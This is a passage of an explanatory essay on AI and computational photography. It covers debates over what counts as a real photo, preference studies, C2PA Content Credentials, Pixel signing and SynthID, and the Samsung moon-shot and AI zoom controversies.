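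Customers can't distinguish the real from the new if nothing is real. The most charitable reading is that Chomet used "real" in two senses. No picture is real in the sense of being unprocessed, but some are real in the sense that someone tried to capture what was there. The second sense is the useful one, though intention is a loose test of whether a picture is real. World Press Photo disqualifies a picture if someone has removed a spot of reflected light from it, whereas Samsung considers removing reflections part of capturing the moment.

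The milder half of Chomet's argument is well founded. In *Interpretable Face Contrast Modeling for Smartphone Portrait Rendering*, Cho, Pochon and colleagues (2026) note that the same portrait can look noticeably different on phones from different manufacturers. The researchers divide facial contrast into overall tones, the area around the eyes and fine skin detail. None of the phones produces a neutral version from which the others depart, so computer processing is not, on its own, a reason to object to a photograph.

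The stronger conclusion, that no picture is real, seems to depend on a chain of small steps. A photo that everyone accepts as real doesn't become unreal when the phone fills in the missing colours at each pixel or removes some noise. A learned noise filter is only slightly different from a conventional one, and a generative enlarger is only slightly different from a learned noise filter. If no single step turns a real picture into an unreal one, the distinction can seem to have been meaningless all along.

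PetaPixel replied that anyone can take a real picture by going outside with a camera that has no generative AI in it. This won't persuade anyone who accepts the chain, since that camera also processes readings from a sensor. The better reply is that a chain of gradual changes shows only that some cases in the middle have no clear answer, not that every case lacks one. There is no exact second when day turns into night, but noon is still day and midnight is still night.

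Photography has clear cases too. When a phone merges a burst of a nearby street sign, the strokes of the letters come from light that the camera recorded, whereas clouds added to a clear sky at the owner's typed request are supplied by the software. Other cases, such as the burst-merging network of Bhat and colleagues, mix recovered and supplied detail, and people may argue about those without either side being wrong. A photo contest still needs to draw a line somewhere among these mixed cases, just as a country needs a voting age, even though the exact position is partly arbitrary.

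The chain also ranks pictures by how much processing they have had, which is the wrong measure. Aligning and merging eight frames takes a lot of computation and can make the picture more faithful to the scene. Pasting a stock photo of a cat onto a sofa takes very little, but it adds something that was not in the scene.

Taken to its extreme, Chomet's claim would also undermine Google's argument. Reynolds argues that an edited picture is truer to an event than the millisecond the camera caught, which assumes that some pictures are truer than others. The two companies' arguments support each other only if Samsung's is limited to the modest claim that all cameras interpret.

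### Which pictures people choose

The best-known blind comparisons are by Marques Brownlee, a YouTube reviewer who hides the phones' names and lets the public vote between pairs of photos. The 2019 edition put 16 phones through a knockout on Twitter, and PetaPixel complained in *Annual ‘Blind Smartphone Test’ Proves that the Brighter Photo Always Wins Online* (2019) that most people mistake brightness for quality. The 2020 edition drew more than 10 million votes. In PetaPixel's *Results From This Blind Smartphone Camera Test Will Surprise You* (2020), Brownlee calls it "kind of the opposite of a scientific test".

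The method had improved by 2023. According to Android Central's *Google Pixels and foldables shine in MKBHD's blind smartphone camera test*, 20 phones photographed the same scenes from the same position on their default settings, and a chess-style rating system ranked them from millions of votes. The Pixel 7a, Google's cheapest phone at the time, came first overall. The iPhone 15 Pro won in low light.

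DXOMARK's 2023 study was smaller and more controlled. Three expensive phones and a professional photographer each captured 405 everyday scenes with people in them. The 123 judges were the 83 people who had posed, 30 professional photographers and 10 DXOMARK experts. They marked the pictures they would not want to post on social media. On a scale where 100 means that nobody rejected a picture and 0 means that more than half the judges did, the portraits averaged 61. Judges heavily penalized pictures in which faces came out dark, but they did not always prefer the brightest or most saturated version, which qualifies the lesson from Twitter. DXOMARK also cautioned that the preferred version did not always look the most natural or have the most accurate skin.

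Tastes differ by place as well. In 2025 DXOMARK collected pictures in Paris, Shanghai and Jeddah and asked people in each region to judge them. Phones from the Chinese maker vivo did well everywhere, which suggests that one set of adjustments can satisfy most buyers. For some images, though, French and Chinese judges had opposite preferences. Indoors, Parisians liked warmer colours and people in Shanghai liked more neutral ones, and both can't be the closest match to the same room. Judges in Shanghai also rejected portraits because the skin was not fair enough. Experts the company invited to discuss the findings thought demand for true-to-life pictures was growing, but the survey did not measure this.

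These comparisons are good evidence that people like pictures that depart from measurement, but poor evidence for Google's claim about memory, because Brownlee's voters had no memory of the scenes. The differences that decided the votes were also mostly in brightness and colour, and none of the tests measured whether people would still prefer a picture after learning that a model had invented part of it. A manufacturer that tuned its phones by votes alone would risk what AI researchers call sycophancy, putting what people like ahead of what is true.

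### Twelve people and their own photographs

To test the claim about memory, researchers need people who were there. Wu, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026), in *I'm happy even though it's not real*, recruited 12 people in Australia, from their twenties to their fifties. Half had little or no experience of generative AI. Each participant brought three photos that mattered to them, about one, five and ten years old, each showing at least one recognisable person. They edited the photos by typing requests to an image model, Flux.1 Kontext.

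Four questions guided the edits to each photo, and participants could skip any of them. One was whether they would change anything to better reflect how they had felt at the time. For two others, they imagined sharing the memory with other people, and the photo framed on a wall or in an album. The last was whether any change would make the photo match their memory of the event better. Afterwards, participants rated each edited picture against its original for realness and emotional connection, and discussed the results in an interview of about 45 minutes.

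All 12 participants in the study put their impression of an event before factual accuracy. Wu and colleagues call this impression "felt memory", meaning how a person remembers an event feeling rather than what a record shows. One woman remembered an unbearably hot day that looked overcast in the photo, so she added sunshine. Participants requested slightly more changes to the ten-year-old photos (48) than to the most recent ones (40). The 105 edited pictures contained 133 requested changes, and the model got 16 of them wrong.

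Another participant asked for the letters of a "Happy Birthday" balloon display to be tidied up. The model misspelled "Birthday", but she still preferred its version and rated its realness 4 out of 5, where 3 meant as real as the original. The balloons had been in order when she first opened the door, but some of the letters had fallen by the time of the photo. The edited picture is close to what Reynolds described. It misrepresents the moment of capture but, apart from the spelling, roughly matches an earlier moment that she cared about more.

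Participants made 62 requests to change surroundings and rated the results as more real than the originals, with an average score of 4.16. Nine of the 12 considered changes to a person's identity unacceptable, and altered faces averaged 2.80. One participant said it was like "looking at another person". Even so, 16 requests were for changes to faces, and two people were pleased with a new smile. Some of the dislike was clearly a reaction to poor results. Three Asian participants were uncomfortable when the model gave them broad, white-toothed smiles that they did not recognise as their own. The study therefore leaves open whether people object to altered faces on principle or only to unconvincing ones.

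The counts also complicate the researchers' main conclusion. They classed only 10 of the 133 requests as attempts to make a photo match memory, and another 14 as adding reminders of the event. More often, people wanted to strengthen a mood (29), make the story clearer to others (25) or adjust someone's appearance (22). Participants skipped the question about matching memory more than any other, 15 times out of a possible 36, because the photo already matched or because they no longer remembered the event vividly. They often wanted a more moving or more flattering picture, which the phrase "authentic to your memory" describes only loosely.

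A 12-person study like this one can reveal motives that a survey might miss and show that some people hold them sincerely, but it can't show how common they are. The questions also invited changes, and one asked directly about feelings, so the design encouraged participants to put feeling first, although they skipped 39 of the 144 tasks. Participants requested every edit themselves and later saw it beside the original. Someone whose phone automatically sharpens a distant face does neither, so the findings support editing on request more than inventing detail when the photo is taken.

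The participants also had doubts. Seven noticed that edits had removed things they wanted to keep. One asked the model to remove a crowd, and it also removed the landmark on a pier that helped her recognise the place. For a moment she was unsure where the photo had been taken. Eight worried that convincing edits could change what they remembered, and experiments on false memory suggest that this can happen. The woman who had removed the crowd also had a photo of herself in a friend's hat, taken after the two had swapped hats on a trip. She had the model replace it with her own hat to make her look more energetic. Afterwards she said the result was so realistic that if it stayed on her phone, "years later I might forget the little story about swapping hats".

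## The case for free editing with disclosure

The woman who feared she would forget the hat swap would have had less to worry about if her phone had attached a note to the picture recording that software had replaced the hat. On a third view of AI photography, people may make whatever pictures they like, as long as a note like this lets others find out how they made them.

On this view, a picture is deceptive only when someone presents it as something it isn't. A computer-generated dragon in a film doesn't deceive the audience, because they know how it was made. Passing the same frames off as news footage would be fraud. If the fault lies in the presentation, it is enough to regulate how pictures are presented, and restricting the editing itself would forbid a great deal that harms nobody.

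Disclosure also avoids some difficulties of the other two views. A father can erase the stranger from his beach photo, and a contest jury can reject the same photo after reading how he made it. Nobody has to check the photo against the father's memory, which only he could do. The long chain of small processing steps behind Chomet's claim about real pictures isn't a problem either, because software can record each step without anyone deciding when the picture stopped being real. Cropping, which is awkward for the record view, is listed in the edit history alongside erasing. World Press Photo's caption rule for re-enactments already works roughly this way.

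But captions can get separated from their pictures, and people can write false ones. Disclosure therefore requires a history of the picture that is stored in its file and hard to forge.

### Google's alternative to the AI label

Google decided against relying on labels for anything made with AI. Lynch and Hanna (2025) explain in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* that when only synthetic pictures carry labels, people wrongly conclude that unlabelled pictures are free of AI, which researchers call the implied truth effect. Google therefore wants to distinguish "media that comes with verifiable proof of how it was made" from media that doesn't, instead of separating "AI" from "not AI".

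AI labels rely on forgers to label their own images, though they have the most reason not to. Proof of origin relies instead on honest photographers, who can supply evidence that forgers have trouble producing.

The difficulty is the second category, which now holds nearly every photograph. On whether people should distrust media without proof of origin, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), the industry group behind the technical standard that Google uses, answers "Maybe" and adds that it does not intend to create two tiers of media. The software developer and photographer Tim Bray is less cautious, arguing in *C2PA Investigations* (2025) that when a shocking picture circulates without such proof, its absence is "a big red flag".

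Missing proof is a stronger red flag when more honest pictures carry proof. Suppose that no fakes carry proof and that a share c of honest pictures does. Finding no proof then multiplies the odds that a picture is fake by 1/(1 − c). If 1% of honest pictures carry proof, the odds rise by only about 1%. If 95% do, the odds rise twentyfold. Until most cameras sign their pictures, C2PA's caution is more suitable than Bray's advice.

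### How Content Credentials work

Content Credentials are a signed record of a file's origin and edits, attached to the file under the C2PA standard. The record begins as statements, which the standard calls assertions. A camera app might record when it took a picture, on which device and by what method. An editing app adds the edits it made, sometimes in great detail. Bray found that the record Adobe's Lightroom had written for one photograph included the exact setting of the sharpness slider.

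The app next ties these statements to the picture with a hash, a short number that a fixed formula computes from a file. One common formula, SHA-256, always gives 256 binary digits, however large the file. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different number, and C2PA describes a match between two different files as practically impossible. The app puts the picture's hash into the record, computes further hashes from the statements, and gathers everything into one summary.

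It then signs the summary with a private key, a secret number that stays with the software or device. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce a new one. Because the summary contains the hashes, one signature protects both the statements and the picture.

A public key doesn't show whose key it is, so a certification authority issues a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to a particular product. A higher authority may vouch for the first one in the same way, and the chain has to end at an authority on a published trust list. According to C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, every decision about trust is based on the signer's identity.

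Certificates usually expire long before people lose interest in the photograph. A time-stamping authority can therefore sign a statement of the time when the app uses a certificate, which lets later readers confirm that the certificate was still valid.

An older edition of the C2PA specification lists, in order, the checks that software makes on a credential. The software finds the most recent record and checks its signature, then the timestamp, then whether the authority has revoked the certificate. It then checks the statements and the records of any earlier pictures used to make this one. Finally, it recomputes the picture's hash to check that the picture matches the record.

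In Android Authority's *It's surprisingly easy to remove Google's digital AI watermark* (2025), a reviewer tried to get past the last check by swapping the credentials of a real Pixel 10 Pro photo and an AI-edited version of it. Google Photos reported the media information as missing, modified or unrecognised, and the official verification website reported tampering. The reviewer found it much easier to delete a credential altogether.

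When a picture is built from several others, the standard treats each source picture as an ingredient and includes its credential in the new record. The record usually leaves out the source pixels, so a later verifier can't check them against the ingredient's hash. The editing app does that check when it adds the ingredient and records the result, which later verifiers rely on. If someone crops a picture in an app that doesn't support the standard, the crop goes unrecorded, and the next supporting app to sign the file implicitly certifies it.

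### What a valid credential proves

A valid credential shows which product signed the record, and that nobody has since changed the record or the protected part of the file. It does not show that the record was correct when it was signed. Bray's example started as a picture from a Leica M11-P, a camera with the standard built in. The signed record gave the wrong date because the photographer had not set the camera's clock. It also gave a focal length of zero and listed a lens adapter, though the photographer was fairly sure there wasn't one.

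A C2PA credential also does not show that the scene was real. C2PA says that "provenance information alone cannot tell you whether the digital content is true". If the Reddit user had photographed the blurred moon on the monitor with a Pixel 10, the phone would have signed a truthful statement that a camera captured the picture, but no hash or certificate would have revealed that the camera was pointing at a monitor. Google likewise tells Google Photos users that credentials do not distinguish real pictures from fake ones.

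The word "authenticity" in the coalition's name can cause confusion. C2PA defines it as a set of facts that a verifier can confirm nobody has tampered with. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, use it for whether the content truthfully represents events in the world, and accuse some of the standard's promoters of blurring the two meanings. C2PA's definition can be enough for someone who holds the disclosure view, but a court usually also needs to know whether the content is truthful.

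Golaszewski and colleagues, who include a researcher from the US National Security Agency, also found that the current standard falls short of its narrower promise. It does not require verifiers to check for revoked certificates. Nikon revoked the certificate of one of its cameras in November 2025, after a photographer used the camera to sign an AI image. Months later, one approved verifier still reported the signature as valid, while another reported it as invalid. The researchers could also replace timestamps without detection. An unchanged image file from a pilot run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed verification in January 2025 but failed a year later.

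Some of the weaknesses come from trying to protect privacy. The standard lets a camera leave certain data out of the hash, so that a photographer can later delete the location without breaking the signature. Google's Pixel 10 Pro did this with location data, which also let someone replace the true location with a false one. Google and C2PA have since adopted some of the team's suggestions, but version 2.4 of the standard, published in April 2026, includes none of the others. The team advises against relying on credentials yet for journalism or legal evidence. These faults matter much less for a family album, because hardly anyone has a motive to forge its credentials.

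### How the Pixel 10 signs a photo

The Pixel 10, released in 2025, brought credentials from specialist cameras to ordinary phones. Its camera app attaches them to every JPEG it takes, and Bray found that owners can't turn them off.

According to Lynch and Hanna, the phone generates its signing keys inside the Titan M2, a separate security chip designed to resist attempts to extract them. Before Google's certification authority issues a certificate, it checks that the request comes from a genuine phone, that the phone started up with an approved version of Android, and that the app making the request is the registered camera app. It also checks how recently the phone received security updates, because the system fails if someone has taken control of the operating system.

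Each key and its certificate are used for only one photo. If the same key signed two, anyone could compare them and learn that an anonymous photo came from the same phone as one posted under a real name. Google's certificate authority also requires no user account and keeps no log of internet addresses, so it can verify the phone requesting a certificate without learning who is using it.

Timestamps normally require a connection to a server, which a photographer at a remote waterfall doesn't have. The Pixel therefore keeps a second clock in a secure part of its main chip, separate from the one the owner can set. The phone corrects this clock whenever it is online and can use it to sign the time of a photo offline, as long as the phone has stayed on since the last correction. Such a clock would have prevented the Leica's wrong date.

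C2PA's conformance programme rated the Pixel camera app at Assurance Level 2, its highest level at the time. Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* explains that the level expresses confidence that what a product signs reflects its intended behaviour. The level therefore rates security, not how much detail the camera invents. Applicants describe their own security design on a form, and Golaszewski and colleagues complain that certification relies largely on this self-reporting, with nobody examining the source code.

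Google protects photographers' privacy with a Pixel credential that establishes only that some genuine Pixel took the picture. This makes it less useful to a picture editor who wants to know whether a photo really came from a certain photographer. Bray's Lightroom credential could help that editor because it contained a chain of identity checks, in which Adobe relied on LinkedIn, which relied on a company that had seen Bray's passport. But one of the users C2PA has in mind is a human rights defender who films police violence at a protest, and who is safer with a phone that never recorded a name. Bray saw the same conflict in the Leica's record, which included the camera's serial number. That number helps people trace a picture, but it could also get some photographers killed.

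### How the metadata sorts captures, composites and AI edits

Credentials use a vocabulary called *Digital Source Type* to describe how a picture was made. It comes from the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, and has a term for each case that matters on a phone.

An ordinary smartphone photo counts as a "computational capture", a term IPTC added in September 2024 for automatic multi-frame merging that uses signal processing or non-generative AI. The Pixel 10 attaches the term to photos from its camera, and Google Photos displays it as "Media captured with a camera". The term gives multi-frame merging its own accurate name, whereas World Press Photo's rules must either permit or forbid it.

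The vocabulary has a term for composites of elements "that are all captures of real life". Google's Add Me fits this description. It adds the photographer to a group photo by combining two shots, each taken by a different person. Android Authority's reviewer found that Google Photos labelled these pictures "Edited with non-AI tools", the same label it uses for a crop or brightness change.

The third term, "Edited using Generative AI", covers inpainting. Bray found its technical equivalent in the file of a desk photo after using Magic Eraser on it, and Google Photos shows such pictures as "Edited with AI tools". Android Authority saw the same label on Pixel 10 Pro photos taken with the generative zoom beyond 30×, even though the owner had only pressed the shutter. (A picture that a model produces from nothing has a separate term.)

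When a photo already has credentials, Google Photos adds every later edit to them, whether or not the tool uses AI. For an old photo without credentials, it creates them only when the owner saves an AI edit, so a picture heavily retouched without AI may have no recorded edit history.

Someone still has to decide which alterations matter when choosing what to disclose, although the disclosure view was meant to avoid that decision. Bray used Lightroom's automatic tools to select a sky and a building, then restored the sky's colour and brought the building's details out of shadow. Adobe advertises both tools as AI, but the credential listed only colour, cropping and drawing. Bray thought this was right because a skilled person could have made the same selections by hand, but admitted that others might disagree. The credential's vocabulary separates generative AI from other tools, which does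 not quite match the distinction between recovered and supplied detail. A network like the one Bhat and colleagues trained to merge bursts would probably count as non-generative, though some of what it adds comes from its prior.

The terms also describe the editing method rather than its consequences. A photo edited with Magic Eraser gets the same label whether the user removed a speck of dust or a person, while Add Me, which can show a gathering that never took place, gets a milder one. Someone willing to read a full edit history could tell these cases apart, but it is less clear how much an ordinary viewer learns from the short version.

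### SynthID, a mark in the pixels

A credential sits beside the picture in the file, and many websites delete it when people upload their photos. Google's SynthID, a watermark for content generated or edited with AI, is a pattern of invisible changes to the picture itself, so it remains when the file's metadata is deleted. Since November 2025, people have been able to upload an image to Google's Gemini app and ask whether Google's AI made or edited it (Kohli and Richardson, 2025, *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*). By May 2026, the company had watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos, according to Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* (2026).

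A credential can hold a detailed history of a picture but is easy to lose, so it helps to add a watermark, which holds much less information but is harder to lose. C2PA's standard also allows an app to use the watermark as a pointer, so that someone who finds a picture without its credential can retrieve it from an online database. OpenAI has adopted both for the images its tools produce.

SynthID, however, can't do what Google hopes credentials will do. It marks pictures made or edited with AI, but a photographer can't use it to show that a picture involved no AI, because a missing watermark may only mean that the AI came from a company that doesn't use SynthID. Used alone, SynthID brings back the division into "AI" and "not AI" that Lynch and Hanna wanted to abandon.

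### Which phones disclose what

C2PA says it has more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live uses of Content Credentials, but the phone makers among them use the standard differently.

Google has gone furthest. In May 2026 it announced that it would extend credentials to video on the Pixel 8, 9 and 10 within weeks. Boone and Rathi introduced the Pixel 11 on 12 August with a new main chip, the Tensor G6. AI edits saved in Google Photos get credentials on the Pixel 11, as they do on other Android phones and on iPhones. The Pixel 11's camera probably signs at least as many pictures as the Pixel 10's.

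In early 2025, Samsung's Galaxy S25 series became the first on Android to include credentials, but only for pictures that its AI tools had generated or edited. These tools include Generative Edit and Sketch to Image, and Samsung also prints a visible line of text on the results, according to Android Authority. PetaPixel's *Samsung’s Image Authenticity Approach is Backward and It’s AI’s Fault* (2025) objected that the standard was originally meant to vouch for real photographs. Labelling only AI images fits Chomet's wish to mark off "the new", but it also encourages the implied truth effect. Samsung has since extended credentials for AI edits to older phones, PhoneArena reported. Four Samsung executives took questions about AI fakes at the company's launch event in February 2026, and Hollister (2026), in *AI deepfakes are a train wreck and Samsung’s selling tickets*, came away thinking that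 the company felt little urgency about them.

Apple (2026) announced in September that a software update later in the year would add the SynthID watermark to most edited images, depending on the edit. The announcement also mentions image metadata, without naming Content Credentials. It introduces Reference Image, a signed and minimally processed version of a photo, as a separate way to show what the camera captured.

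Apple doesn't accept that disclosure makes every edit acceptable, either. According to *Apple's Camera Chief Thinks AI Can Give You Superpowers*, the Photos app won't generate new pixels on the main subject's face or let the owner erase that subject. The Extend tool, which generates scenery beyond the edge of the frame, works once per picture and adds at most 25%. If Apple thought disclosure was enough, it would have no reason for these limits, since the watermark would be there either way.

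## Whether moon shots and AI zoom recover detail or supply it

Apple's limits apply to edits that owners request. Owners taking a long-zoom photo only press the shutter, and they often can't get close enough to the subject to check the result. The longest-running dispute about such photos concerns the moon, which an ordinary phone camera shows as a small white blob.

### Huawei's moon mode

Huawei's P30 Pro, on sale in spring 2019, had a zoom of up to 50× and a feature called Moon Mode, which the camera suggested when it detected that the user was aiming at the moon. According to Android Authority's *HUAWEI P30 Pro 'Moon Mode' stirs controversy* (2019), the user guide said the mode would help capture the moon's beauty along with "fine details like moonbeams and shadows", but did not explain how it worked.

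Wang Yue, a Chinese technology columnist, photographed the moon from several angles, tried the mode on other objects, and concluded that the phone was placing existing pictures of the moon into its owners' photos. According to PhoneArena, a user of the social network Weibo similarly got the phone to turn a blurry blob into a much clearer moon.

Huawei denied that the mode replaced anything, arguing that this "would require an unrealistic amount of storage space" because its AI recognised more than 1,300 kinds of scene. That argument is weak, since replacing the moon would require only one stored picture, which fits easily on a phone. A better reason to doubt Wang's results was that Android Authority could not reproduce them on its own P30 Pro.

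FView, the review site that employed Wang, called the claims a "serious mistake" and fired Wang. Two months later the site's founder, Peng Lin, made much the same accusation in a 25-minute video, Quartz reported. Peng wanted Huawei to state in its advertising and on the phone's screen that software was adding detail to moon photos, and planned to sue as an ordinary consumer. Peng objected mainly that Huawei credited the craters to its 50× zoom. By this account, the pictures misled buyers about the lens, even if they showed the moon correctly.

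### Input's investigation of Samsung

Samsung faced the same accusation in January 2021. The technology site Input had photographed the moon at 100× zoom with the new Galaxy S21 Ultra, and the picture showed craters, while an iPhone 12 Pro Max produced an overexposed disc. Readers suspected a trick, and the YouTuber Alexi Bexi posted a video in which the Samsung phone seemed to add lunar texture to something that only looked like a moon.

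Input's reviewer tried to reproduce this with a clove of garlic on a black background and with a photo of the moon on a monitor. Another reviewer, Michael Fisher, tried a ping-pong ball on a black blanket, first without and then with light from a phone's flash. The phone added no craters to any of them. Max Weinbach, a journalist known for leaks about Samsung, searched the camera app's code and found no stored picture of the moon. He did find a function whose name included "SetMoonWeight" in a super-resolution component, and guessed that Samsung used a model trained specifically on the moon.

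Input photographed the moon with a Sony camera and long lens, a setup worth about $4,800. When the reviewer laid the Sony picture over the Samsung one, the surfaces matched almost perfectly. Input concluded that the Samsung photos were "most definitely not fake".

The careful comparison showed that the craters were in the right places, but a network that had learned what the moon looks like would also put them there. The match therefore doesn't settle readers' question of whether the phone recovered the detail or supplied it. The garlic and the ping-pong ball tested only whether the phone could recognise the moon. Samsung said that its model had learned from hundreds of thousands of images, so it isn't surprising that it didn't mistake garlic for the moon. To find out where the craters came from, someone needed an object that the phone would recognise as the moon but that had no craters to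 photograph.

### The blurred moon on the monitor

Daring Fireball's *Reddit Post Seemingly Proves That Samsung’s Galaxy S-Series ‘Moon Photos’ Are Fake* (2023) recounts that in March 2023 the Reddit user ibreakphotos started with a sharp picture of the moon, shrank it to 170 by 170 pixels and applied a Gaussian blur, which averages each pixel with those around it. At that size each pixel covers at least 20 kilometres of the moon's surface, so the shrinking alone removed the smaller craters, and the blur softened the remaining detail.

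The user then enlarged the blurred picture on a computer monitor and, according to Android Authority (2023), zoomed in on it with a Galaxy phone from across the room. The phone produced an image of the moon with sharp craters.

Software can sometimes partly reverse a Gaussian blur, because the blur follows a fixed formula. A defender of Samsung could therefore still have objected that blurring a picture doesn't erase it. The follow-up tests address this objection and several others.

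In one test, ibreakphotos clipped the highlights, turning the brightest parts of the picture pure white. Every pixel in those areas had the same value, so even perfect deblurring software would have no detail to restore there. Allison Johnson reported in The Verge that the phone still added moon-like texture to the white areas. Deblurring therefore can't explain all of the detail.

HotHardware's *Are Samsung’s Space Zoom Moon Shots Fake?* describes another test, in which a Galaxy S23 Ultra was shown two blurred moons, one full and one half. The phone sharpened the full moon and left the half moon blurred. General-purpose sharpening would have improved both, so the extra detail must have depended on the phone recognising the full one as the moon.

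The user also pasted a plain grey square onto the blurred moon, and the phone added lunar texture to it. Like the clipped highlights, the square contained no detail to recover. The result also counts against the simplest version of Wang's theory, that the phone pastes in a finished picture of the moon. A picture pasted over the whole disc would have covered the square with the craters that belong there. The texture on the square suggests that software was redrawing whatever it received in a lunar style.

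HotHardware nevertheless took the tests as strong evidence of an overlay, and Daring Fireball called Samsung's photos a scam. MacRumors' *Samsung 'Fake' Moon Shots Controversy Puts Computational Photography in the Spotlight* (2023) contrasted Samsung with Huawei, which it said simply pastes an image file of the moon onto photos. Android Authority had failed to confirm this in 2019. ibreakphotos made the milder claim that Samsung's moon photos were not necessarily "outright fabrications" but not "entirely genuine" either.

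That description fits the evidence better. The testers deliberately removed the detail, so any that reappeared had to come from somewhere else. In a photo of the real moon, the lens does record something, and merging a burst of frames may recover some of the larger features. The tests show that the phone can supply craters, but they don't measure what share of the craters in an ordinary moon photo it supplied.

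### How both of Samsung's claims can be true

Samsung describes the process on a support page. Its Scene Optimiser software, which recognises what the camera is pointing at, has recognised the moon since the Galaxy S21 series. When it does, the phone lowers the brightness so that the moon isn't a white disc, which also makes an early evening sky look darker than it was. A stabilising feature holds the moon steady in the frame. When the owner presses the shutter, the phone merges more than ten images into one with less noise. A "detail enhancement engine" based on deep learning then removes the remaining noise and enhances the details further.

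On 14 March 2023, after the Reddit test, Samsung told PetaPixel that its software "does not apply any image overlaying to the photo". PetaPixel added the statement to its article *Samsung Accused of Faking Zoomed Photos of the Moon with AI*. PetaPixel found it hard to understand how software could enhance the details of a picture that had none.

Jon Porter, writing in The Verge, described a flow chart in which Samsung identifies the engine as a convolutional neural network, a common type of model for processing images, and compares its output with a "Reference with high resolution". Engineers usually train such a network on degraded copies of sharp originals, and what it learns is stored in internal numbers called weights. If every original shows the moon, the weights come to encode what the moon looks like. The phone then needs only the weights and holds no image file of the moon, so Weinbach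 could not have found one.

Samsung can truthfully deny using an overlay, which would copy pixels from a particular stored picture, even though its phones add craters that the sensor never recorded. The phones use a trained network that computes new pixels from the captured ones and from what it learned in training.

In its 2023 statement to PetaPixel, Samsung denied only that it used an overlay, but its earlier denial went further. In 2021 it told Input that it applied neither overlays nor "texture effects", because these would give similar-looking objects the same texture whenever the software misidentified something. Two years later the software misidentified a picture on a monitor as the moon and added a lunar texture, even to a grey square.

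Input distinguished between correcting a photo and adding "separate imagery" to it, but a learned prior fits neither category well. Samsung's training pictures shaped the craters in the owner's photo, but the phone didn't copy the craters from any one of those pictures. A yes or no answer to whether the photo is fake leaves this out, so it is more useful to ask which details came from the light the camera captured.

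### Why the craters are usually right

Few subjects suit a prior better than the moon. It turns once on its axis in the time it takes to orbit the Earth, so it always shows us nearly the same face. PetaPixel adds that it is static, has little visible depth, and is always lit by the same source. Most of the craters that Samsung's network supplies are real and appear where a better camera would have shown them, and Input's comparison with the Sony supports this.

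A feature of a photo passes the dependence test if it would have been different had the scene been different. In a moon photo, some features pass and others fail. A crescent in the sky produces a crescent in the photo, since Samsung's software recognises every phase. According to the support page, the enhancement doesn't activate when the moon is behind clouds. The moon's place in the frame and the roofs below it also depend on the scene. The fine texture fails the test, because the phone added it to the photo even after ibreakphotos had removed it from the scene.

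A defender might reply that this failure doesn't matter. The test is about what the photo would have shown if the moon had looked different, but for practical purposes the moon always looks the same. Sailors rely on a printed tide table without anyone measuring the sea that day, because tides are predictable. If a source is almost always right, it seems pedantic to complain that it would have been wrong in circumstances that don't arise.

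That reply succeeds for someone who wants to know what the moon looks like. Supplied craters are about as trustworthy as the reference pictures behind them. But supplied texture can't reveal anything unusual about tonight's moon, such as thin smoke that softened its surface. Astronomers who want to record a rare event on the moon have reason to use another camera.

However, few people photograph the moon to learn about its craters. Most want to remember the sight or show what their phone can do, and the enhanced picture does no harm as a keepsake. Google's Michael Specht defended some AI corrections by appealing to what the eye sees, but that argument doesn't support the enhanced moon, because the photo shows far more than the grey patches a person sees when looking up. The enhancement has to be justified by people liking the result.

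The same picture is misleading as a demonstration of the phone. Daring Fireball noted that nobody was getting comparable 100× photos of anything except the moon. Even Input, which cleared Samsung, warned that subjects the software didn't recognise would probably look like "grainy mush" at that magnification. A buyer who took the moon photo as a sample of the zoom would reasonably expect to read a distant sign just as clearly, and would be disappointed. Even if every crater were correct, the photo would have given that buyer a false idea of the zoom, which is what Peng had complained about in 2019.

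### Google extends the method to almost everything

In 2023, Johnson contrasted the moon test with Samsung's ordinary zoom processing, which sharpens a distant building but "won't add windows to the side of the building". PetaPixel also thought the technique worked only on the moon. An odd counterexample had already appeared that March, when another Reddit user posted a zoomed photo of a distant building in which what looked like Korean or Chinese characters had replaced the windows. Nobody could translate them, and PetaPixel could not establish which camera features had been on.

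In August 2025 Google announced Pro Res Zoom, which extends the zoom on the Pixel 10 Pro and Pixel 10 Pro XL to 100×. It relies on what Google called "the first diffusion model we’ve run in Pixel Camera". 9to5Google's *Google rolling out Pixel Camera 10.3* (2026) reported that the company shortened the name to Pro Zoom in March 2026. That August, Google raised the limit to 120× on the Pixel 11 Pro.

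The Pixel 10 Pro's longest lens magnifies five times and sits in front of a 48-megapixel sensor. A picture at 100× uses a twentieth of the sensor's width and height, or one four-hundredth of its area, which leaves about 120,000 pixels (roughly 400 by 300). At 30×, where the generative stage begins, about 1.3 million remain. A burst of frames adds some information, but the model still has to fill a large gap between 120,000 pixels and a picture that looks sharp on a phone screen.

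According to Google's *See Pixel 10 Pro's new zoom tech in action*, the software starts from the few shapes and colours the camera captured and "fills in the rest of the missing information". It uses a diffusion model that, unlike most, removes noise in a single step. Google's Isaac Reynolds told The Verge that an early version took about a minute on the phone and that the team had cut this to four or five seconds.

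Samsung's moon model had to learn only one, nearly unchanging object, while Google's has to handle anything a user might photograph and so has much less prior information about any particular subject.

Google took several precautions. The camera does not apply the diffusion model to people it detects. Above 30×, each press of the shutter produces two pictures, one with generative AI and one without, according to Google's *Take high-quality photos on your Pixel phone or tablet*. Some phones come with the model installed, but other owners have to download it before using the feature. In the Google Photos gallery, an AI sparkle marks the enhanced version, and its credential records the use of AI.

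Android Authority's *The Pixel 10 Pro's 100x zoom is Google's most controversial use* (2025) demonstrated why faces need special treatment. The reviewer ran the same small, coarse picture of a face through a diffusion model eight times, enlarging it threefold with the same settings each time. The results differed in the eyes, eyebrows, hairline and facial structure, enough to look like slightly different people. Nobody would notice such differences in a distant tree. The model was not Google's, and the face was AI-generated, so there was no real person to compare the results with. But the small picture was compatible with many faces, and the model produced a different one on each run.

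Distant people still look unclear with the exclusion in place. In Tom's Guide's *I captured these 100x Pro Res Zoom photos*, many faces looked more like paintings than photographs, although one woman who stood closer appeared in impressive detail. Painterly blur is arguably the right result for a face that the camera couldn't resolve, because viewers won't mistake it for an accurate likeness. Google's exclusion doesn't cover lettering, which can also identify a person, a car or a place.

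### What testers found at 100× and beyond

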